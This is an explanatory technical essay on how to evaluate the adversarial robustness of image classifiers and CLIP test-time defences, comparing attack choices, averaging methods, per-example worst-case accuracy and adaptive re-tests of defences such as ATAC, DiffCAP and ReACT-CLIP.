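BIM is a gradient attack that takes many steps. The transferred version uses images made on a different model. NATTACK uses no gradients and instead uses the model's outputs to find which kinds of random change are likely to fool it. Convex trains a network so that its resistance to small changes can be proved. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions, and ADP combines networks trained to differ in their predictions.

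ADP matches PGD training under FGSM, at 56.0% accuracy, but falls to 12.2% under BIM and 2.4% under NATTACK. The further drop under NATTACK, which uses only the model's outputs, suggests misleading gradients (often called gradient masking), because a gradient attack should normally do at least as well. Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking image by image, since there should be very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

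RSE shows the opposite pattern. It withstands NATTACK about as well as PGD training does, and under NES, another query-based attack, it scores 79.7% compared with 66.7% for TRADES. Its randomness makes the replies to queries unreliable. But Dong and colleagues averaged over that randomness in their gradient attacks, and one of these, BIM, cut RSE's score to 23.5%. Testing only with NES would have ranked RSE above both adversarially trained models.

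The undefended and PGD-trained networks score almost the same under the transferred attack, 70.3% and 70.2%, although BIM run directly on the undefended network fools it every time.

A separate column for each attack also reveals when a defence has overfitted to one of them. Adversarial training can teach a model to resist only the attack used in training, as it did with the FGSM-trained networks that failed against PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the training attack, even if it was once the strongest known, because the defence has been tuned against it.

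Two versions of the same attack can be informative if they differ in strength. An attack with more steps should never do worse than one with fewer. These are Malik and colleagues' accuracies for six test-time defences of CLIP on CIFAR-10 at 4/255:

| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| MAC | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| DOC | 37.7% | 43.6% |
| Defend-CLIP | 70.1% | 79.2% |
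| AOM | 74.3% | 83.4% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 77.7% | 83.0% |

All six defences do better against the supposedly stronger attack. The attack targeted plain CLIP, so the extra steps made the images better at fooling CLIP but apparently easier for the defences to repair. For instance, ReACT-CLIP's measure of how heavily an image has been attacked was higher after 100 steps, so it applied a larger correction. Neither column is therefore close to a worst case for the defended system.

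AOM's accuracy is 83.4% on attacked images but only 55.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its correction works on attacked images but damages clean ones, which a table without a clean accuracy column would not show.

### Why near-duplicate attacks add little

BIM, the basic iterative method, is nearly the same attack as PGD but starts from the original image instead of a random point nearby. Dong and colleagues left PGD out of their comparison because the two usually give similar results. Carlini and colleagues say that running both is less useful than running one of them with a different kind of attack.

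Near-duplicate attacks can also distort an average. Suppose a defence scores 50% under PGD and 10% under Square Attack, for an average of 30%. Adding two close variants of PGD, on which it also scores 50%, raises the average to 40% and makes the table look more thorough, although the defence is no better.

Carlini and colleagues recommend a short table of varied attacks, each adapted to the defence, over a long table of similar attacks with standard settings. A paper should also report step counts, step sizes and other attack settings, because they can greatly change an attack's success rate.

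### How rankings change with the budget

A result at one perturbation budget may not hold at another. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was more accurate than PGD training under direct attack at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). They therefore recommend a curve that shows accuracy at every budget.

One run of an attack that searches for the smallest successful change to each image gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. Suppose the attack needs changes of 1, 3, 3, 6 and 10 steps on the 255-point colour scale to fool a model on five images. Accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 1/255, 40% at 3/255, 20% at 6/255 and 0% at 10/255. PGD works at a fixed budget, so the researcher has to repeat the attack at each budget or search for the smallest successful budget on each image.

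Malik and colleagues' averages over 12 datasets show how much a single budget can hide:

| Defence | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-TPT | 55.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% | 13.1% |
| Defend-CLIP | 47.4% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 10.6% |
| MAC | 23.7% | 33.3% | 19.0% | 8.8% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

SS-TPT, which tunes the text prompts for each image, is almost eight points ahead of Defend-CLIP at 1/255, ten points behind at 4/255 and ahead again at 16/255. Either method could look better depending on which budget a paper reports.

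The curve is also a check on the attack. An attacker allowed to change each colour value by 4/255 is also allowed to change it by 1/255, so true worst-case accuracy can never rise with the budget. MAC's accuracy rises from 23.7% at 1/255 to 33.3% at 4/255. An attacker with the larger budget could reuse the images made at 1/255 and reduce MAC's accuracy to 23.7%, so the published 33.3% overstates worst-case accuracy by at least 9.6 points.

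ReACT-CLIP's accuracy also rises, by 2.6 points. Malik and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to tell from clean images, so the defence leaves some of them uncorrected. This explanation is reasonable, but a capable attacker would exploit that behaviour by using less than the full budget.

At very large budgets, accuracy should fall to chance or below, and a curve that stays high suggests that the attack isn't working properly. Malik and colleagues extended their tests to a budget of 32/255, where ReACT-CLIP still scored 58.9%.

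Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. Two models may both fall to 0%, one after ten steps and the other after a hundred. The difference matters if each query costs the attacker money or risks detection, but much less if the attacker has a copy of the model, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that an attack has run for enough steps by doubling the number and confirming that it doesn't succeed more often.

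### When an average over attacks misleads

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an invented example of a model with 99% accuracy on clean images and 97%, 89% and 1% accuracy under three attacks. Its average accuracy under attack is about 62%, which makes the defence look fairly strong, but an attacker can use the third attack and reduce accuracy to 1%.

The average is the right number if the mix of attacks is known and doesn't respond to the defence. Suppose a company knows from its records that 90% of the attacks it receives are of the first kind, 9% of the second and 1% of the third. Its expected accuracy under attack is

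0.90 × 97 + 0.09 × 89 + 0.01 × 1 = 95.3%.

This weighted average is more useful to the company than the plain one, which assumes that all three attacks are equally common. Both averages stop being valid once attackers notice that the third attack works.

An undefended model can have a respectable average accuracy under attack. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a nominal budget of 0.06, or about 15/255. The network scored 87.7% under the BSR attack, 18.7% under FGSM and 0% under PGD, for an average of 35%. By the paper's measure of image distortion, BSR's typical change to a colour value was about a sixth of FGSM's, so BSR seems to have left most of its budget unused. Including BSR raises the average without testing the model much.

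Averages can also put defences in the wrong order. These figures are calculated from all 11 attacks in Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests:

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 64.8% | 55.8% |
| PGD training | 60.8% | 48.3% |
| RSE | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| Convex | 43.8% | 32.9% |
| ADP | 38.8% | 2.4% |
| No defence | 28.1% | 0.0% |

RSE's accuracy is seven points higher than Convex's on average, but nine points lower under the strongest attack on each defence. RSE's randomness disrupts the query attacks, which raises its average. The undefended network's average of 28% comes almost entirely from its accuracy under the four transferred attacks, out of 11 attacks in total.

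The same thing happens with R-Adapt+ and FARE. Nie and colleagues report six attacks at 4/255, counting the parts of AutoAttack separately. R-Adapt+ leads FARE by 5.1 points on the average of the six, but by only 0.7 when each defence is scored on the attack that lowers its accuracy most. R-Adapt+ leads by eight or nine points under FAB and Square Attack, but these attacks are poor evidence for a defence because they leave even undefended CLIP with 27.7% and 17.6% accuracy, while PGD reduces it to zero.

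### The per-example worst case

Reporting the lowest accuracy under any one attack is an improvement, but it assumes that the attacker uses the same attack on every image. Goodfellow shows what this misses with a test set of two images:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Better attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Error rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

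If two attacks each leave a model with 50% accuracy but fool it on different halves of the test set, an attacker who tries both on every input and keeps whichever works reduces its accuracy to 0%. Goodfellow calls this attack bundling and added it to CleverHans, a software library for testing models against attacks.

Let s(i, a) be 1 if the model is right on attack a's version of image i, and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy under the strongest single attack is

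minₐ [ (1/N) Σᵢ s(i, a) ],

and the per-example worst case is

(1/N) Σᵢ [ minₐ s(i, a) ].

Worst-case accuracy can be calculated in two ways. One takes the accuracy under each attack and reports the lowest. The other, per-example accuracy, counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Per-example accuracy is never higher than the lowest single-attack accuracy, which is never higher than the average over attacks. All three scores use the same attack results, so a researcher who records the outcome for each image under each attack can report per-example accuracy without running more attacks.

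In Goodfellow's extreme case there are n images and n attacks, and each attack fools the model on a different image. The model's error rate is then 1/n under each attack but 100% under the bundle. With 1,000 images, each column of the table would show 99.9% accuracy for a model whose worst-case accuracy is zero.

Real results are rarely so extreme, because different attacks tend to succeed on the same fragile images. Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-example worst case. In Croce and Hein's tests, for example, the full AutoAttack lowered one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by only two percentage points more than Square Attack alone.

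Readers can't calculate per-example accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly under every attack, from a table that only lists accuracy per attack. In Dong and colleagues' tests, TRADES had 84.9% clean accuracy, 56.8% under BIM and 55.8% under NATTACK, so the two attacks fooled it on 28.1% and 29.1% of the images. If NATTACK fooled it on every image that BIM did, accuracy under both attacks together is 55.8%. If the two sets of images don't overlap, it is 84.9 − 28.1 − 29.1, or 27.7%. The true figure could be anywhere in this range, but is more likely to be near the top.

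The per-example score also helps to compare two defences when defence A does better under one attack and defence B under another. Carlini and colleagues consider such mixed results useless, especially if one of the attacks is weak. Taking the worst case on each image gives one number for each defence, and these numbers can be compared if both defences were tested under the same threat model.

Bundling also works within a single kind of attack. Running PGD from ten random starting points and counting any success amounts to a bundle of ten attacks. On a model for handwritten digits, Goodfellow found that a bundle of a 40-step PGD, a 1,000-step PGD and random noise was slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone, and that repeating the attacks from several starting points made it stronger still. To save time, the attacker can stop working on an image as soon as one attack succeeds, as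 AutoAttack does.

### Attackers who cannot try everything

The per-example worst case assumes that the attacker can test many altered versions of an image before committing to one. Goodfellow discusses several situations in which that may not be true:

- An attacker without any access to the model cannot see which version works. A partial substitute is to test each version on several other models and choose the one that fools the most.
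- A service may ban accounts that appear to be trying out attacks. An attacker with a private copy of the model can experiment there and submit only the final image.
- An attacker may not know the image in advance and may have little time to alter it. Even a perfect copy of the model doesn't solve this problem.
- A model that uses randomness may give a different answer when the attacker submits the chosen image again.

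The per-example score is too pessimistic for an attacker who has none of the workarounds. The lowest accuracy under a single attack may be a better estimate, because it measures accuracy against someone who picks one method beforehand and uses it on every example.

Randomness can also make a defence look worse than it is. Suppose a model classifies each attacked image correctly 90% of the time, whatever the attack. If a researcher runs ten attacks and marks the image as wrong after any single error, the model passes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Most of those failures are due to chance, and the attacker could not count on repeating them. Goodfellow suggests running the model several times on each altered image and choosing the image that works best for the attacker on average. The researcher can then test the model on that image with fresh runs.

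### Averages over datasets

Malik and colleagues' main results cover 12 datasets, five settings (clean images and four budgets) and 12 methods, counting undefended CLIP. That makes 720 accuracies, or 60 after averaging over datasets. The methods would be hard to compare without some such summary, but averaging treats accuracies on very different tasks as interchangeable.

One problem with averaging accuracy across datasets is that chance accuracy varies. Nie and colleagues' 16 datasets include PCAM, where the model classifies tissue images by whether they contain cancer, and Country211, where it identifies the country in which a photograph was taken. Guessing gets about 50% on PCAM, which has two classes, and about 0.5% on Country211, which has 211. R-Adapt+ scores 52.4% on clean PCAM images, barely above chance, and 17.8% on Country211, nearly 38 times chance. Yet PCAM adds about three times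 as much to the average.

For clean accuracy a on a dataset with K equally common classes, one correction is

(a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. PCAM's 52.4% becomes 0.05 and Country211's 17.8% becomes 0.17. The correction is less suitable for attacked images, because a successful attack can push accuracy well below chance.

PCAM also makes defences look robust. R-Adapt+ scores 49.6% on it under attack, which is 95% of its clean accuracy, but its clean accuracy was barely above chance.

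Weighting datasets equally is also a choice. Malik and colleagues' datasets range from 1,880 test images of textures to 30,607 images in Caltech256, so each texture image counts about 16 times as much in the average as each Caltech256 image. Some datasets overlap in content, much as BIM and PGD overlap as attacks. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10 all contain small pictures of everyday objects or animals, and together they make up a quarter of the score. In a separate average over ImageNet and four variants, ImageNet-R has a weight of one fifth, while ordinary photographs, from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, have two fifths. Someone who needs a model for drawings or satellite images would want different weights.

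An average can also hide a complete failure on one dataset. AOM averages 50.6% clean accuracy but scores only 6.1% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes. Undefended CLIP scores 42.6% on the same images, and guessing would score 10%. At 1/255, AOM has the second-highest robust average of all the methods, 55.9%, but scores only 15.4% on EuroSAT.

A lead in the average may come from very few datasets. ReACT-CLIP is 2.6 points ahead of AOM on average at 1/255, but CIFAR-100, Food101 and EuroSAT account for almost nine tenths of that lead. Over the other nine datasets, its lead averages less than half a point, and AOM is ahead on three of them, including CIFAR-10. AOM is also ahead on ImageNet-R, by 54.3% to 53.2%, though with 1,000 images that difference could easily be due to chance.

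At 4/255 and above, ReACT-CLIP beats every rival on all 12 datasets and on ImageNet-R. This is much stronger evidence of a general advantage under this attack than the size of any average, because no way of weighting the datasets could reverse the result.

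## Do the scores hold when the attacker knows the defence?

Test-time defences usually lose much of their measured robustness when an evaluator designs an attack specifically against them. Many published scores don't show this loss, because the researchers attacked the model without the defence and then applied the defence to the resulting adversarial images.

*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the attacker has full access to CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know that the user has added a defence. Like ReACT-CLIP, FPT-Noise detects attacks by comparing how far weak and strong random noise move an image's embedding. It adds a counterattack to suspicious images and combines the results for several flipped and cropped copies. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, it raises CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from 0.07% to 56.9%, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10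 from 0.03% to 76.9%.

AutoAttack does more damage than ten-step PGD to undefended CLIP, but slightly less once FPT-Noise is in place, when accuracy is 56.9% under AutoAttack and 55.1% under PGD. Deng and colleagues explain that AutoAttack changes the length of the embeddings more, and their defence uses that length to recognise attacked images. An attacker who knew this could choose an attack that changes the length less.

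### Is it enough to attack the model alone?

Carlini and colleagues call success against an unaware attacker a bare minimum. They argue that the evidence for a defence has to come from serious attempts to break that particular defence. Researchers developed the standard attacks against earlier defences, so those attacks may well work poorly on a new one, even if it is weak. Carlini and Wagner once tested defences against an unaware attacker, but only to show that some failed even then. They now ask researchers not to cite that work to justify such tests.

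One reply is that some real attackers know the model but not the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that chooses products on web pages. Anyone who supplies content for a page can download the open model behind the agent and alter a product photo to make the agent choose that product, without knowing how the agent's operator cleans the images. Carlini and colleagues accept that a test for one specific threat will differ from a test of worst-case safety.

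The other reply is that the simple test takes less work. A researcher can attack the undefended model once and reuse the images for every defence in a table, whereas adaptive attacks need separate work for each defence. The simple test is therefore useful for discarding bad ideas early.

But an attacker can prepare for likely defences without knowing which one is in use. Lin, Guo and colleagues tested heavy JPEG compression (quality 20) on 126 photographs that a model had to answer questions about. The model's accuracy was 70.6% against a set of attacks that included one built to survive qualities from 60 to 95. Adding an attack built for qualities from 10 to 95 cut accuracy to 58.5%, even though the attacker never learned the actual setting.

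### Why standard attacks can fail against a weak defence

A defence can deprive an attack of useful gradients without becoming robust. Rounding and yes-or-no thresholds can do this, and so can a long chain of calculations, where the gradient may shrink to almost nothing or become enormous before it reaches the image. Dai and colleagues credit a significant gain in robust accuracy to a blurring step in their purifier that blocks gradients from reaching the attacker. An attacker with the code could probably rewrite that step, so the gain may not last.

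Randomness causes a different problem, because a defence that adds fresh noise gives a slightly different gradient on every run.

Many test-time defences also run their own optimisation on each image. If a defence takes 40 steps, the attacker has to run all 40 for every step of the attack. An evaluator short of computing time may stop the attack before it has run enough steps to test the defence properly.

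Evaluators have two main tools for these problems:

- Gradient approximation, often called BPDA, runs the real defence to get the model's answer but uses a simpler function to estimate the gradient. The usual choice is to pretend that the defence returns the image unchanged.
- Averaging over randomness, often called EOT, runs the defence several times and uses the average gradient. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 16 runs cut it to a quarter.

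The usual approximation works well only if the defence leaves the image nearly unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression. The approximation is much less effective against diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to clean images.

Evaluators can avoid the approximation by computing the full gradient. But a diffusion purifier can take several hundred steps, and *NADD* (2026) notes that computing gradients through all of them needs significant resources. Its tests use an approximation where computing the full gradient is infeasible. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), earlier evaluators recommended full gradients with averaging and estimated robustness at about 47%.

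An attack described as "adaptive" may still be unsuitable for testing a defence. Zhang, Bi and colleagues say in their introduction that they tested CLIPure against "the strongest adaptive attacks", but gradients could not pass properly through CLIPure's purification steps.

### Nine defences re-tested in 2022

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. "Adaptive" in the title refers to the defences, which adjust the image or the model during use. All nine were less robust than originally reported. The table shows the eight tested at 8/255.

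| What the defence does | Reported | Re-tested | Base model alone | Running time, compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer designed to settle into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| HD: attacks all the labels at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-Adv: makes the model surer of its answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes the image look clean to a trained detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
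| Reverses the attack by comparing altered copies | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Makes predictions for two altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Repairs the image using a second network | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The first five base models were already robust through adversarial training, and none of the five defences made them more robust. The last three defences were added to models with little or no robustness. Only the generative purifier helped much, and it still left its model far less robust than the adversarially trained ones. FPT-Noise also helps adversarially trained models less than ordinary ones, even under an attack not designed to counter it. It adds 52 points to ordinary CLIP's average under PGD, but only about 3 to 6 points to three adversarially trained versions.

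In 2021, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 67.79% under AutoAttack for the defence that reverses attacks. They made the attacked images against the base model, without the defence, and then passed them through the defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the model. The base model was robust, so most of the supposedly attacked images that reached the defence were clean. The lowest accuracy they reported, 63.83%, came from a different attack.

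Croce, Gowal and colleagues first repeated the AutoAttack test and got 67.0%. They then used an attack that kept the most harmful change it found for each image, even if that change had not fooled the base model. Accuracy fell to 63.9% with the defence and 59.4% without it, so the defence still seemed to help. When they attacked the whole system, approximating gradients and averaging over 16 runs, accuracy with the defence fell to 58.4%. This removed the apparent gain, though the one-point gap below the base model could be due to chance.

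The re-test may have understated the defence's robustness. The defence compares each image with others in the same batch, but the re-test used batches of 50 instead of 512 to fit on one graphics processor, and the attacker could alter the whole batch. Croce, Gowal and colleagues therefore built a version that used separate images hidden from the attacker. This version did no better than the base model, even under attacks made on the base model alone.

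Anti-Adv failed because it only makes a model more confident in the answer it already gives. This disrupts attacks that use the model's scores, but should almost never change the answer itself. An attack that used only the final label reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence.

### ATAC and TTC

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, tested their own defence for CLIP against adaptive attacks. ATAC makes five flipped or rotated copies of an image and measures how each copy's embedding differs from the original's. If dᵢ is the difference for copy i and d̄ is the average of the n differences, the defence computes

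τ = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d̄).

The differences tend to point in scattered directions for clean images and in similar directions for attacked images. When τ is above 0.85, ATAC shifts the original embedding along the average direction of the differences.

Under ordinary ten-step PGD at 4/255, ATAC scores 91.8% on CIFAR-10, more than undefended CLIP scores on clean images (85.1%). Su and Balogh attribute this to the attack using the correct label, a problem Malik and colleagues call label leakage. They also tried a version of PGD that requires no knowledge of ATAC and pushes each image towards a chosen wrong label, which reveals less about the correct one. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 53.5%, and the average over six datasets fell from 81.4% to 35.4%.

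Their two adaptive attacks do use knowledge of the defence. "Lure" tries to trigger the correction and make the corrected answer wrong, while "Avoid" tries to keep the correction from being triggered. They designed similar attacks for TTC, the test-time counterattack. These are the robust accuracies at 4/255, with averages calculated from the rows:

| Dataset | ATAC: PGD | Lure | Avoid | TTC: PGD | Lure | Avoid |
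|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.3% | 5.8% | 11.3% | 9.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Caltech256 | 90.9% | 15.8% | 47.5% | 27.3% | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| OxfordPets | 87.5% | 10.8% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| StanfordCars | 70.8% | 4.2% | 18.3% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EuroSAT | 66.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% | 13.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| DTD (textures) | 76.1% | 3.3% | 15.4% | 11.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Average | 79.7% | 7.7% | 24.6% | 16.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

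The published averages differ slightly from these. For ATAC they are 76.7%, 7.2% and 24.3%, and for TTC they are 16.5%, 1.3% and 2.8%. Both defences lose most of their robustness on either set of figures. Part of TTC's loss may come from its smaller counterattack budget, which was 2/255 in the adaptive tests and 4/255 in the main comparison.

Su and Balogh describe ATAC's remaining robustness as nontrivial and note that it is higher than TTC's. The adversarially trained PMG-AFT is a more demanding comparison. On the same six datasets, it averages 7.6% under PGD aimed directly at its weights, almost the same as ATAC under Lure. ATAC therefore loses the lead of more than 70 points that it has under the standard attack. It is still much more accurate on clean images, averaging 57% against PMG-AFT's 34%.

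### DiffCAP's captions

DiffCAP does far better in adaptive tests by Fu and colleagues, who developed it. They attacked two caption models at 8/255, first with an attack that ignored DiffCAP, then with one that used gradient approximation, and finally with one that added averaging. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO with DiffCAP in place.

| Caption model | Clean | Attack ignores DiffCAP | Gradient approximation | With averaging |
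|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 92.4 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA | 122.2 | 123.4 | 115.9 | 114.9 |

At the lowest score in each row, OpenFlamingo keeps 86% of its clean score and LLaVA keeps 94%. These results are encouraging, but the attacks may have been too weak to show how robust DiffCAP is. The approximation treated the purifier as though it left the image unchanged, which is doubtful for a diffusion model, though it may be less wrong here because DiffCAP alters images less than DiffPure. Averaging over only three runs also cuts random error by less than half.

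Some results also look odd for a well-adapted attack. Averaging should normally help the attacker, but it left the defended score higher in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. When LLaVA answered questions about text in images, its accuracy was 24.3% under the attack that used gradient approximation and 22.7% under the attack that ignored DiffCAP. An attacker can always fall back on the simpler attack, so Croce, Gowal and colleagues advise that adaptive attacks should be stronger. With so few images, chance could explain some of these reversals.

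The images made with gradient approximation also seem to have worked much better on the undefended model. They reduced OpenFlamingo's score to 27.1 without DiffCAP but only to 79.9 with it. The attack may have found changes that fool the caption model but don't survive purification.

Lin, Guo and colleagues independently reproduced DiffCAP's ImageNet-R results closely, scoring 86.6% on clean images and 80.4% on attacked ones, compared with the published 87.2% and 81.1%. However, the attacker in that test did not know about the defence. Fu and colleagues ran their adaptive tests only on captions and questions, so their paper has no adaptive score for ImageNet-R. Independent adaptive tests of ATAC or DiffCAP on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-R or COCO are hard to find.

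### Does the dataset matter?

For defences that work on CLIP's embeddings, an adaptive test takes about the same time per image on any dataset, because CLIP resizes every image to the same size. Su and Balogh report about 0.65 seconds per image for their attacks on ATAC, on both CIFAR-100 and Caltech256. At that speed, one attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take under two hours, and one on all 30,000 ImageNet-R images would take about five and a half. But their adaptive accuracies are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests they used only about 240 images per dataset.

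Diffusion purifiers take much more computation to attack. Fu and colleagues used 100 images per dataset in their adaptive tests, compared with 500 in the main ones, to keep the computation manageable. DiffCAP takes about 1.1 seconds per image, so an attack with 50 steps and three purifier runs per step needs 150 purifications, or nearly three minutes per image, excluding the caption model. At that rate, 100 images would take about four and a half hours, and all of ImageNet-R would take about eight weeks on one graphics processor.

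Attacks that work better can take even more computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) first attacked a diffusion purifier on 100 images at 8/255, but accuracy was higher than without the attack, so the gradients were useless. It then attacked a weaker version with only nine diffusion steps, starting from 64 correctly classified images. Worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1%, but the attack took two high-end processors two days, or about an hour and a half of processor time per image. Some of the fall may be due to chance, since the purifier's randomness alone can cause errors.

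Small samples make the results less certain. Undefended OpenFlamingo scored 90.1 on clean images in DiffCAP's adaptive test and 79.7 in the main test, apparently because the adaptive test's 100 images were easier to caption. That 10.4-point gap is almost as large as the 12.5 points the defended model lost to gradient approximation. The loss is more reliable than a comparison between the two tests, because both scores used to calculate it come from the same 100 images.

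The dataset can also affect the result of an adaptive test. ATAC has nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-100 and OxfordPets under PGD, but under Avoid it has 11.3% on CIFAR-100 and 45.8% on OxfordPets. In the 2022 re-tests, the defence that makes images look clean to a detector lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but raised it from 10.5% to 29.1% on SVHN, a set of house numbers. The base model for SVHN was unusually weak, and Croce, Gowal and colleagues could get more than 40% on that dataset with ordinary adversarial training.

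If researchers attack a defence thoroughly on CIFAR-10 and only briefly on COCO, it will tend to look more robust on COCO, even if the dataset itself makes no difference. In their protocol, Lin, Guo and colleagues check for this by extending an adaptive attack from 60 steps to 180 to see whether accuracy keeps falling.
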